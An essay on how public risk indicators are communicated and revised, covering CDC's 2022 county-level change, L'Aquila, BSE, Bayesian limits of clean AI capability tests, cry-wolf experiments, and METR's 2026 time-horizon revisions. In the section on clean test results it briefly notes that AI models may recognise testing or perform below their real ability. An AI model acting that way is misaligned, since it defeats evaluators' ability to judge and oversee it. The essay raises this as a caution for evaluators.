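From September 2020, CDC rated "community transmission" in each county by weekly new cases per 100,000 people and the share of tests that were positive. The four levels were blue (low), yellow, orange and red (high), and red began at 100 cases or 10% of tests positive. On 25 February 2022 the agency introduced "community levels", which had only green (low), yellow (medium) and orange (high). These depended mainly on the past week's COVID-19 hospital admissions and the share of hospital beds filled by COVID-19 patients. Cases mattered less, though a county with 200 or more a week per 100,000 people could not be green.

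A county with 190 weekly COVID-19 cases and eight hospital admissions per 100,000 people, and with COVID-19 patients in 6% of its hospital beds, would have gone from red in the morning to green in the afternoon when the scale changed. On the old scale, "low" had meant fewer than ten weekly cases per 100,000 people.

CDC's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels* (2022), the slides that accompanied the announcement of the new scale, put over 97% of counties in the old scale's top two levels, where the agency had advised everyone to wear masks indoors. Planetizen's *CDC Relaxes Guidance to Allow Most Americans to Ditch Masking* (2022) quotes an Associated Press figure of roughly 95%. On the new scale, 37.3% of counties were high, 39.6% medium and 23% low, and only the high counties kept the general advice to wear masks. About 1,800 to 1,900 of the country's 3,100 or so counties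 therefore lost that advice in a day. Because the new scale had no red, every red county changed colour, including those that stayed at the top level.

Part of the improvement was real, because the winter Omicron wave was fading quickly. At its press briefing, CDC (2022) said that only about a third of counties had been low or medium on the new measure a week earlier. By 10 March, more than 98% of Americans lived in low or medium areas (CDC, 2022). But the difference between the maps of 24 and 26 February came mostly from the change of definition.

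The agency had good reasons for the change. Most people now had some immunity from vaccines or earlier infections, and Omicron cases were less likely than cases of previous variants to lead to a hospital stay. CDC wanted to protect hospitals and the people most at risk, and to be able to ask for masks again if things got worse. The old scale had also stopped distinguishing one place from another, much like the yellow terrorism alert, since 99.6% of counties were red in mid-January. A Chicago reporter suggested that CDC was following state governors who had already announced an end to mask rules. Rochelle Walensky, CDC's director, replied that it had been considering hospital measures for some time.

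Another reporter, from the San Jose Mercury News, pointed out that readers mostly wanted to know how to avoid catching or spreading the virus, but the new levels were about strain on the health system. Walensky answered that anyone could still wear a mask, and could look up the amount of disease in their area and decide for themselves. CDC's technical brief later warned that a low level did not mean the virus had stopped circulating or that people at high risk could drop their precautions, but few people who glanced at a green county would have read it.

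There is some evidence that people underestimated the spread that summer. *Perception of Local COVID-19 Transmission and Use of Preventive Behaviors* (Czeisler, Lane and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 4,934 adults in metropolitan Detroit and DuPage County, Illinois, who had tested positive in June or July. Transmission was at the top of CDC's old scale throughout, but half the respondents described it as low or moderate, and only 14% as high. Those who thought it was high had three times the odds of regularly wearing a mask in public as those who thought it was low. The survey can't show how much the new community levels contributed to the underestimates. The researchers note that some people may have based their answers on those levels, but media coverage had also dwindled, and people who already worried about COVID-19 may have been more likely both to notice the spread and to wear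 masks.

### Did the new levels predict deaths?

Before the launch, CDC worked out what each scale would have shown on five earlier dates. The table adds the figures for February 2022.

| Date | Stage of the pandemic | Old scale: substantial or high | New scale: high | New scale: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2021 | After the Alpha wave | 68.8% of counties | 10.6% | 67.3% |
| 30 July 2021 | Delta rising | 79.5% | 30.1% | 49.6% |
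| 3 September 2021 | Delta peak | 99.0% | 79.6% | 8.1% |
| 5 November 2021 | Between Delta and Omicron | 88.0% | 40.1% | 38.3% |
| 15 January 2022 | Omicron peak | 99.7% | 96.5% | 0.2% |
| 24 February 2022 | Omicron fading | Over 97% | 37.3% | 23.0% |

The July row is the most worrying. Half of all counties, with 58% of the population, would have been green while Delta was spreading, but only 8% of counties would have been green five weeks later. A resident who treated green as a forecast would have been badly misled. On the old scale, four-fifths of counties were already at the top two levels in July, but so were two-thirds in March, after the previous wave had passed.

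CDC judged the scales by how well they predicted deaths three weeks later, and the new one did better. Its correlation with death rates was 0.3 across counties, against 0.2 for the old scale, and 0.7 across states, against 0.5. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The county correlation is still weak, accounting for about 9% of the variation, although death rates in small counties fluctuate so much that no scale could predict them well. CDC also tuned the new thresholds on much the same data it used to test them, which tends to overstate how well a scale predicts.

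Xiang's *The CDC implements a community-level metrics program to inform COVID-19 policy* summarises a study by two outside researchers, Joshua Salomon and Alyssa Bilinski, who assessed how well the high level predicted deaths, as if it were an imperfect medical test. Three weeks after an area first reached the high level, weekly deaths averaged 2.6 per 100,000 people. If the whole country had that rate, about 1,200 Americans would die each day. Lower thresholds would have caught more of the dangerous periods in advance, but with more false alarms than the CDC's.

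This is a choice about values, and CDC never told the public how it had weighed missed dangers against false alarms. Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023), in *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, complain that the agency did not choose its thresholds to match any particular death rate, so it is hard to know what "high" means. The same is true of "low". They propose that publishers state how bad they consider a missed danger relative to a false alarm, and set the cut-off by the same comparison used to decide whether a precautionary upgrade is worthwhile. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is a 50% chance of high mortality in three weeks. It is 33% for somebody who thinks a miss is twice as bad ("better safe than sorry") and 67% for somebody who thinks it is half as bad ("don't cry wolf").

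The link between hospital admissions and deaths kept changing as new variants arrived and immunity grew, so Bilinski and her colleagues also re-estimated it from the most recent weeks of data to keep their risk levels current. These adaptive levels predicted deaths and intensive care use better than fixed thresholds did, and admissions alone often worked as well as admissions, cases and beds together. But the same number of admissions can mean high risk one month and not the next, which ordinary readers would find harder to follow.

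### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

In the spring of 2009, a long series of small tremors was frightening people in L'Aquila, a city in the mountains of central Italy. The national commission on major risks met there on 31 March. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

According to an editorial in Science Chronicle (2016), the scientists at the meeting raised the possibility of a major earthquake but did not say one was certain. But Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, was overtly reassuring in public. He told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, a theory that seismologists reject.

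Some residents had been going outside whenever the ground shook. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. News Sniffer's *L'Aquila earthquake scientists win appeal* reports that the judge, Marco Billi, concluded that 29 of the victims died because the reassurances had led them to change their behaviour. Billi stressed that he was punishing the defendants for analysing the threat badly, not for failing to predict the earthquake. He also held them responsible for taking part in what he called a "media operation", according to Physics World.

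On appeal, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proved the meeting caused residents to act as they did, and that the scientists could not be held responsible for De Bernardinis's statements. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* also quotes one of the six scientists, Giulio Selvaggi, who said he had shown the meeting a hazard map with L'Aquila in purple, the highest category. The appeal court cleared all six in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's supreme court confirmed the acquittals a year later and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

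The conviction that survived in the L'Aquila earthquake case was that of the official who had reassured the public, although people often describe the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict the earthquake. Nobody can know how many of the dead would have slept outdoors without that reassurance. An honest message would have said that a large earthquake was unlikely that week, that nobody could rule one out, and that L'Aquila was one of the most dangerous places in Italy for earthquakes whether the tremors stopped or not. It would have been less comforting, but it would have given people with old stone houses a reason to keep going outside.

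### British beef and the absence of evidence

British ministers reassured the public about beef for much of a decade. Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") in British cattle in 1986. In 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood advised the government that the disease was most unlikely to affect people, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras.

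On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, as a new form of the fatal brain disorder Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. It has killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers had believed the risk was remote and had feared an irrational scare. But the inquiry concluded that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake, and that people felt betrayed after the 1996 announcement.

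For years officials could truthfully say that there was no evidence of harm to people. But the human disease takes many years to appear, so someone who ate infected beef in the mid-1980s would almost certainly have been healthy in 1990 even if the beef was dangerous. The absence of cases in 1990 was therefore almost no evidence that the beef was safe.

### What a clean test leaves open

The same reasoning applies to a test of an AI model, and Bayes' rule shows how much a clean result should reassure us. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 70% of the time when it is there and wrongly reports it 10% of the time when it is not. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability, and the test would miss 60 of them. Of the 800 without it, 720 would test clean. So 780 models would test clean, and 60 of them, or about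 8%, would have the ability.

If the test detects the ability only 40% of the time, it misses 120 of the 200 models that have it. Of the 840 models that test clean, 120 have the ability, so a clean result on this weaker test lowers the experts' estimate only from 20% to about 14%. The table shows how the answer depends on the starting estimate.

| Chance before the test | Chance left after a clean result, if the test detects 70% | Chance left after a clean result, if the test detects 40% |
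|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |

Whether 8% is low enough depends on how much harm would result if the experts are wrong. Under Bilinski and her colleagues' rule, a developer should still treat the model as dangerous if missing a real danger would be more than about 12 times as harmful as needless restrictions. With the weaker test, the threshold is six times. Many would say that a miss is much worse than that for an ability that could help somebody kill thousands of people.

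A second clean result helps if the second test fails for different reasons from the first. If two independent tests each detect the ability 70% of the time, a clean result on the second would cut the remaining chance that the ability is present from 8% to under 3%. Running the same test twice helps far less, because both runs share its flaws.

Suppose testers ask a model to carry out a simulated attack 100 times and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If p is the success rate and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the result is compatible with a success rate of up to roughly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, when every attempt fails, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

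A 3% success rate is small for a single attempt, but an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row, and long simulated attacks are too expensive to run that many times. The published results for The Last Ones, the network attack in the proposed minimum threshold for hacking, came from ten runs per model. Zero successes in ten runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

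### Saying that an AI model is below a threshold

When a developer announces "our tests found no evidence that the model has reached our threshold", it may be telling the truth, but many readers will take this to mean that the model is safe. The statement describes the model on the day of the test, and users may later give it better tools. It covers only the dangers that somebody tested for, and it concerns one severe ability, whereas a parent may want to know whether the chatbot is safe for a teenager.

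AI models may also recognise that they are being tested, or perform below their real ability, and in either case a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks.

The most useful extra fact would be how often the test misses an ability the model has. Developers could estimate this by running the test on models already known to have the ability, perhaps because outside experts had drawn it out with more time and better tools. If the test detected the ability in seven of ten such models, the 70% in the calculation would have some basis, though ten models is a small sample. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell whether a clean result came from a strong test or from one that could never detect the ability.

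A developer could then publish something like this:

> We have not found that this model can break into a well-defended network. It failed all 100 of our test attacks, but a success rate of up to about 3% would fit that result. Our tests have missed this ability in about three out of ten models that had it. We think there is still roughly an 8% chance that this model has it, so we are keeping the extra restrictions. We will test again within three months, or sooner if we give the model new tools.

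The 8% depends on a starting estimate of 20%. That estimate is a judgment, and the developer should say so and explain where it came from. A developer that can't defend any starting estimate should leave out the 8% and keep the rest. Outsiders can check the failures, the missed cases and the restrictions, which together make it hard to read the announcement as a promise of safety.

### False alarms

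A publisher worried about false reassurance will be tempted to warn more often, but this has drawbacks too. In the example above, the test is positive for 140 of the 200 models that have the ability and for 80 of the 800 that do not, so more than a third of its positive results are false. With the weaker test, half are false.

Besides holding back useful products, false alarms may make people ignore later warnings, which is known as the cry wolf effect. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with a game about icy roads. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights, and the roads froze on 18 of them. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night incurred a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer advised most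 of the players whether to salt, and the researchers varied the chance of frost at which it recommended salting.

| Chance of frost that triggered the advice | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Frosts without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 |
| 20% (the best rule for the player's money) | 45 | 29 | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 |

Even the best rule gave false alarms on nearly two-thirds of the nights when it advised salting. Frequent false alarms are unavoidable when a precaution is cheap and the harm is expensive. Raising the threshold for advising salting reduced false alarms but quickly led to missed frosts. At the 40% setting, the computer missed most frosts.

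People followed the advice less and made worse decisions when nearly every night brought a warning. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no reliable difference to either, but adding the probability of frost improved both. Players who saw the probability alongside the advice made choices that cost about $50 a night less on average. They also trusted the forecasts a little more, 2.74 against 2.49 on a six-point scale. A player who has read "25% chance of frost" has little reason to feel deceived by a mild morning. But in the experiments on unemployment and COVID-19 figures, ranges never raised trust, perhaps because those readers never saw how the numbers turned out.

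The players were mostly about 19, had only a small cash prize at stake, and learned the next morning whether each warning had been right. With AI, a false alarm may be impossible to identify for years. If a developer restricts a model and nothing bad happens, the restrictions may have worked or been unnecessary, and the public will probably assume they were unnecessary. The game is therefore better evidence about frequent warnings, such as alerts about AI-assisted scams, than about a single warning of catastrophe.

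Probabilities can also make people too relaxed. In an earlier version of the game, the penalty was $6,000, so salting was worthwhile once the chance of frost reached 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, players who saw the probability salted less often than players who saw only a temperature. They seem to have treated a low probability as a reason not to act. An 8% chance that a model can break into defended networks could have the same effect if a developer published the number alone, so the restrictions belong in the same sentence.

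## What happens to trust when a metric is revised

Players of the road-salting game learned by morning whether a forecast had been right, but readers of an AI risk indicator rarely find out whether it was right. They are more likely to see the publisher revise the figure, and have to decide whether the revision is careful work or a reason to stop believing the indicator.

Readers' reaction to a revised metric should depend on the kind of revision. They may fairly trust the publisher's checking a little less after a correction, but not after an update. A publisher that never updated would deserve more suspicion than one that did. After a redefinition, the gap between the old and new figures is only weak evidence of whether the risk has changed. It is unclear whether the public tells these revisions apart, because no experiment seems to have shown people the same change described in each of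 the three ways. Most existing research concerns weather forecasts and COVID-19.

### Changing a forecast and getting it wrong

In October 2016, forecasters warned western Washington State of historic winds that Saturday. By late Friday they could see the danger receding, but they did not immediately downgrade the forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) uses the episode to illustrate a common belief among forecasters that the trust lost by changing a forecast outweighs the benefit of the change.

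They tested this belief in three experiments with almost 700 students, who played consultants advising schools whether to close for snow. Each player saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, both for Wednesday's snowfall, and then advised closing if they expected six inches or more. Afterwards they learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale. Sometimes the forecast changed between Monday and Tuesday, and sometimes Tuesday's forecast was wrong.

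| Average trust after the outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast stayed the same / changed | 3.21 / 3.07 | 3.32 / 3.12 | 3.40 / 3.05 |
| Final forecast right / wrong | 3.35 / 2.93 | 3.42 / 3.03 | 3.45 / 3.00 |
| Changed but right / unchanged but wrong | 3.25 / 2.96 | 3.29 / 3.10 | 3.21 / 3.11 |

Changing the forecast lowered trust by 0.14 to 0.35 points, and getting it wrong lowered trust by about 0.4 every time. The bottom row comes closest to the choice the Washington forecasters faced. Players trusted the forecaster who changed and was right more than the one who held firm and was wrong, although in the third experiment the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Changes lowered trust the most in that experiment, the only one in which every change crossed the six-inch line. A revision that moves an AI model across a risk threshold may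 likewise reduce trust more than one of the same size that does not.

The players drew sensible conclusions when a forecast changed. When they estimated the snowfall themselves, they gave Tuesday's forecast about seven times as much weight as Monday's. In the first experiment, they also expected a slightly wider range of outcomes after a change. In the second, when Tuesday's forecast was only four inches, they advised closing 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it had not. People apparently take a revision as a sign that a figure is uncertain, even when the publisher gives no range.

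This is harder to apply to AI. The players saw from the measured snowfall that the revised forecast had been right, but nobody will ever observe a model's true time horizon. Readers of an AI indicator can therefore see that the figure changed, but not whether it got closer to the truth. Burgeno and Joslyn also cite research in which people expected a forecast that had moved up or down to keep moving in the same direction, so readers may treat one revision as a hint of the next.

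### Does a stated probability soften the effect of an error?

Joslyn and Jared LeClerc used the road-salting game to study this question in a 2012 article. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes a similar experiment in detail. About 300 students played 120 nights each. The temperature forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half of the nights and by twice that on the other half. Players saw a temperature alone, a temperature with the chance of frost, or a temperature with advice on whether to salt.

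Larger forecast errors led to worse decisions in every group, but players who saw the chance of frost lost less. Compared with perfect play, players who saw only a temperature lost about $140 a night when the errors were small and $521 when they were large. Players who also saw the chance of frost lost $91 and $355. The chance of frost rose when the forecasts got worse, but players without probabilities salted less often, while players with them salted more often.

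Players who saw the chance of frost trusted the forecasts more overall (2.58 against 2.14 on a five-point scale). But larger errors lowered trust in every group, and showing the probability did not reliably reduce the drop.

These results come from players who saw the better forecasts first. Those players rated the better forecasts 2.86, while players who started with the worse forecasts later rated the better ones 2.36, and the probability no longer reliably affected their trust or decisions. Ranges may therefore help very little if a publisher adds them only after a run of bad figures.

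The probability also has to be accurate. In their first snow experiment, Burgeno and Joslyn told half the players the probability of six inches or more, which ranged from 30% to 60%, but this had no effect on trust. Heavy snow fell on half of the occasions whatever the stated chance, so the probabilities had no predictive value, which the researchers suspect is why they didn't help.

The economists Ana Galvão and James Mitchell studied how people respond to uncertainty in the UK's gross domestic product (GDP), a figure that its publisher routinely revises. In a two-wave online experiment, some people saw only the headline estimate and others also saw words or graphics showing how uncertain it was. Most people already understood that GDP figures are uncertain. The extra information made people less likely to take the estimate at face value but did not lower their trust in the data. Numerical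 displays such as intervals and bell curves also brought people's expectations of the uncertainty closer to the statisticians' own estimates.

That is good evidence for publishing the likely size of revisions, but it covers what people believed about the estimate, not how they reacted to a revision. Batteux and colleagues came closer to testing that reaction with an imaginary vaccine. Its promoter lost less trust after bad news if the original claim had included a range.

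### When projections and advice reverse

Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner, who study government at Cornell University, studied revisions in a more political setting. They ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020, when projections of COVID-19 deaths were shaping lockdown decisions. According to Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study*, the third experiment tested how people reacted to major reversals that followed new findings, and whether the framing mattered.

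Kreps and Kriner write in their abstract that playing down uncertainty can raise support in the short term, but that reversals "may temper these effects or even reduce scientific trust". According to Cornell's press release, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), alarming language about the consequences of inaction raised support for using the models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. A publisher who exaggerates can therefore gain support at once, while any loss of trust comes later, when the projection changes.

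The study's press release and abstract differ on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. In the press release, Kreps says that politicians and the media can acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence in science. According to the abstract, emphasising uncertainty can erode trust in some contexts. Perhaps trust falls only when communicators dwell on uncertainty rather than acknowledge it briefly.

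It also mattered who criticized the models. Support for using them fell by 13% after people read a quotation criticizing them from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York. Criticism from Republicans had no such effect, apparently because people expected it. If the same is true of AI, a revision will damage trust in an indicator most when someone on its own side complains. For example, METR would lose more trust if a safety researcher called its corrections careless than if an industry lobbyist did.

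In an online experiment in early April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the latest official projection of COVID-19 deaths. They reminded some participants that President Donald Trump had earlier played down the threat. These participants moved their own estimates less towards the projection and reported less trust in the government. The outdated reassurance thus made people respond less to a newer and better figure, which is another reason for publishers to avoid overconfident early statements. But the reminder may have lowered trust because people disliked the president's original claim, whether or not it later changed.

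Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* and designed their test to avoid it. They showed 300 people in Canada and the United States short passages about official statements on masks, symptomless spread, distancing and children. One version stressed that the advice or the science had stayed the same, and the other used similar wording to stress that it had changed. People who read the version stressing change rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 lower for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. Canadians who read that version were also less willing to download a contact-tracing app, but Americans were not.

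In a second study, with 1,399 Americans, Gretton and colleagues first gave some participants a short warning that research keeps improving, and that authorities who consistently follow the best evidence will end up changing their advice. The table shows how trustworthy participants then found public health authorities.

| Average rating out of seven | Advice stayed the same | Advice changed |
|---|---|---|
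| No warning | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Warning beforehand | 4.98 | 5.08 |

The warning removed the penalty for changing advice, partly by lowering the trustworthiness ratings of authorities whose advice had stayed the same. Expertise ratings showed the same pattern. A publisher who warns of revisions that never come may therefore lose a little trust. On these averages, the warning raises trustworthiness on balance if the chance of a revision is above about 40%, and perceived expertise if it is above about 60%. These cut-offs are rough because the differences are so small. METR revised its chart or the notes on it in January, March, May and November 2026, so it should certainly give the warning.

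The participants read the changes within minutes of reading the warning. Nobody knows whether a notice posted on a website in January would still protect a publisher in November, or whether anyone would have read it.

### Two death counts and a jobs report

Until August 2020, Public Health England counted anyone who died after testing positive for COVID-19 as a COVID-19 death, however long ago the test was. The academics Yoon Loke and Carl Heneghan pointed out in July that nobody could officially recover under this rule, since a person who got better and was killed by a bus months later would still be counted. On 12 August the government limited the headline count to deaths within 28 days of a positive test, the limit Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland already used. The UK total fell overnight by 5,377, to 41,329.

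The revision redefined which deaths were counted, although critics of the old rule would call it a correction. It did not show that the epidemic had been milder than people thought. A separate count, based on death certificates mentioning COVID-19, was already above 50,000. Anyone who saw only the headline could conclude either that officials had exaggerated the toll or that they were now hiding deaths.

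In March 2022, the US CDC corrected an error in its online tracker, whose software had been counting some deaths that were unrelated to COVID-19. The correction removed 72,277 deaths across 26 states, including 416 deaths of children, which cut the tracker's figure for children by 24%. CDC's note on the tracker mentioned a coding error and lower counts but not the size of the change, so people had to learn that from the press. The correction came less than three weeks after CDC changed the colours of its county map, and people who remembered both changes might well have connected them.

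No pollster seems to have asked about trust in the death count just before and just after either revision. The nearest evidence for Britain is *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists*, a November 2020 survey in which fewer people said they trusted coronavirus science "a lot" than recalled trusting it that much in March. The recount fell between those dates, but so did the first wave, a lockdown and months of argument about both. The researchers also acknowledge that relying on people's memories of March may have distorted the answers.

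A routine update can have worse consequences than a correction, as happened with the US jobs figures in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every month, publishes an estimate, and revises it twice as late replies arrive. On 1 August 2025 it cut its estimates of job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000, to 19,000 new jobs in May and 14,000 in June. The same day, President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said, without giving evidence, that the figures had been rigged.

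The bureau had done much of what the experiments recommend. It followed a schedule it had published in advance, and a technical note in each release gives a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs either way for the monthly change. But the public saw a single figure without that margin. We can't know whether a range in the headline would have made any difference to a president who wanted better numbers. Polls taken afterwards can't show how much the revision itself damaged trust, because the accusation and the dismissal came within hours of it.

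### METR's two revisions in early 2026

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks and new testing software. In the announcement, it labeled the new method version 1.1, showed the old and new estimates together, and linked to the data behind both. The table shows the old and new estimates, in minutes, for the seven models that have both in that comparison.

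| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR wrote that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, and six of the seven did. The new estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, 3.6 minutes, was just below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. Readers who had looked at the intervals had little reason to be surprised by the other six changes, even the 55% jump for GPT-5.

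The revision had more effect on the trend. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress since 2023 looked faster. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which means horizons growing almost sevenfold a year instead of four- or fivefold. Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models.

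The January change was an update, a correction and a redefinition at once. METR added 73 tasks, which provided new evidence. It also altered 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. The new mix of tasks probably had a different spread of difficulty, and METR acknowledged "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". METR ran the same tasks on the old and new software and found that the switch had little effect. But it did not show how much of the change in each estimate came from repaired tasks and how much from added ones, so readers cannot tell how far the old figures were wrong and how far they measured something different.

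The revision also made the estimates look more certain than they had become. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, because METR had increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions, compared with 6 of the original 14, and METR had estimated the length of the others. Indirect uncertainty therefore rose even as direct uncertainty fell. METR disclosed these figures, but the chart shows only the narrower intervals.

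The second revision corrected METR's fitting software. Until 3 March 2026, the software penalised steep curves, which made each model's success rate seem to fall more gradually with task length than the data implied. For strong models, this overstated the task length at which they succeed 50% of the time. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so a horizon that METR now gives as 12 hours could have been 15 before. The penalty also tended to shorten the horizons of weak models, so it had probably made progress look a little too fast.

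METR explained the mistake later that month in a long post that showed the faulty formula beside the correct one and charted the effect on every model. METR then tested other choices it could reasonably have made, most of which would also lower the latest 50% horizons. Readers therefore know which way the next revision is more likely to go. This is better than a general warning that figures may change, but it raises the question of why METR does not lower its central estimate now.

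The March post still describes the data as version 1.1, so readers can't tell from the version number alone whether a quoted horizon predates the correction. Articles from February and April could give different horizons for the same model, both labeled version 1.1.

Nobody seems to have surveyed METR's readers after either revision. At least one commentator who follows the chart closely treated the faster doubling time as the main news of the January release, while conceding that it might result from METR's choice of tasks. The press also reported METR's November update as important news, so the March correction did not stop journalists from using the chart. This is very weak evidence of trust, because journalists also quote figures they doubt.

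### Companies that rewrote their pledges

AI developers revise their promises as well as their measurements. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 AI Safety Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Its reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

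Some of the companies gave competition as the reason. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, and commits it to saying so publicly. These arguments are serious, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But AI developers were already competing when the companies made the pledges, so the same arguments applied then.

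The reason for a revision matters for trust because the warning that worked in Gretton and colleagues' study told people that advice changes when the evidence improves. A company that relaxes a pledge because of its rivals has not learned that its model is less dangerous. It would instead have to warn people that its promises depend on what other companies do. Nobody seems to have tested how people respond to such a warning, and it is difficult to see why it would reassure them.

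Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers on the panel share its concerns. Readers can check that the wording of a pledge changed, but calling the change a betrayal or a sensible adjustment is the panel's judgment.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since expressed support for the option of a wider pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, such a pause would require well-resourced companies in several countries to stop at the same time, on terms that others could verify. The proposals do not define what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide. Nobody could show that a company had broken a pledge this vague, so it will never need an embarrassing revision.

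The institute revised its own measure in the same edition. It kept 35 indicators and added two, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI. It printed each company's previous grade next to the new one. Meta's grade rose, those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the others did not change. The institute did not publish what the grades would have been with the original 35 indicators, so the new indicators could account for part of any fall.

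OpenAI's drop from C+ to C was also narrow. Its score was 2.28, and a C+ appears to start at 2.3. If all six domains count equally, the overall score averages 42 grades, six from each of the seven reviewers. Raising any three by one step, such as from C to C+, would have added about 0.02 and kept OpenAI at a C+. OpenAI's downward arrow looks the same as the one for xAI, which fell from a D to an F.

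### Revision practices that a publisher can test

Publishers could deal with most of these problems by announcing a revision policy beforehand, numbering each version, showing the old and new series side by side, and keeping a dated log of changes.

A revision policy should say what would lead the publisher to change a figure and how large past changes have been. The warning experiment and the GDP experiment both support this, though neither followed people until a real revision. The policy should also cover the rules attached to a threshold. For example, a company could promise not to weaken a pledge within six months of a model reaching the threshold the pledge covers.

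Version numbers help only if they change whenever the method does. METR could have called the January method 1.1 and the corrected one 1.1.1. The version should also appear in the image and the downloadable data, since people will share both without the web page.

Showing the old and new series side by side lets readers tell a change in the world from a change in the measure. A publisher can do this by calculating the latest reading with both methods for at least one edition. Companies could do the same with revised pledges by stating what the old rule would have required for their current model. If the old rule would have required a pause and the new one does not, the company should tell readers.

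A dated log needs to give the kind of revision, its size and its direction. CDC's note on the 72,277 deaths left out the size. METR could have logged its March revision like this:

> Version 1.1.1 (3 March 2026) corrects an error in our curve fitting that had made the newest models' time horizons too long. The fix lowered them by up to 20% and changed older models' time horizons less. We ran no new tests, so the correction adds no new evidence about what the models can do. The version 1.1 figures are still available.

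Publishers could test all four practices in one experiment. Participants would read an AI indicator, see a revised figure a week later, and rate their trust in the number and in the source separately. The researchers would switch each practice on or off at random, which gives 16 versions of the page. Because half the participants would see any given practice, about 800 people would be enough for the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 of a standard deviation on either kind of trust. Detecting an effect half that size would take over 3,000. The researchers should also ask participants whether the revision means that AI has become more dangerous, since a practice that protects trust but leaves people confused about that is not very useful.

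Readers can also use a log of revisions to judge whether a publisher deserves trust. If its first estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, its revisions should go up about as often as they go down. Six revisions in a row in the same direction would then happen by chance about once in 32 times. Readers who saw such a run in a company's safety estimates would have good reason to adjust its next estimate in the same direction.
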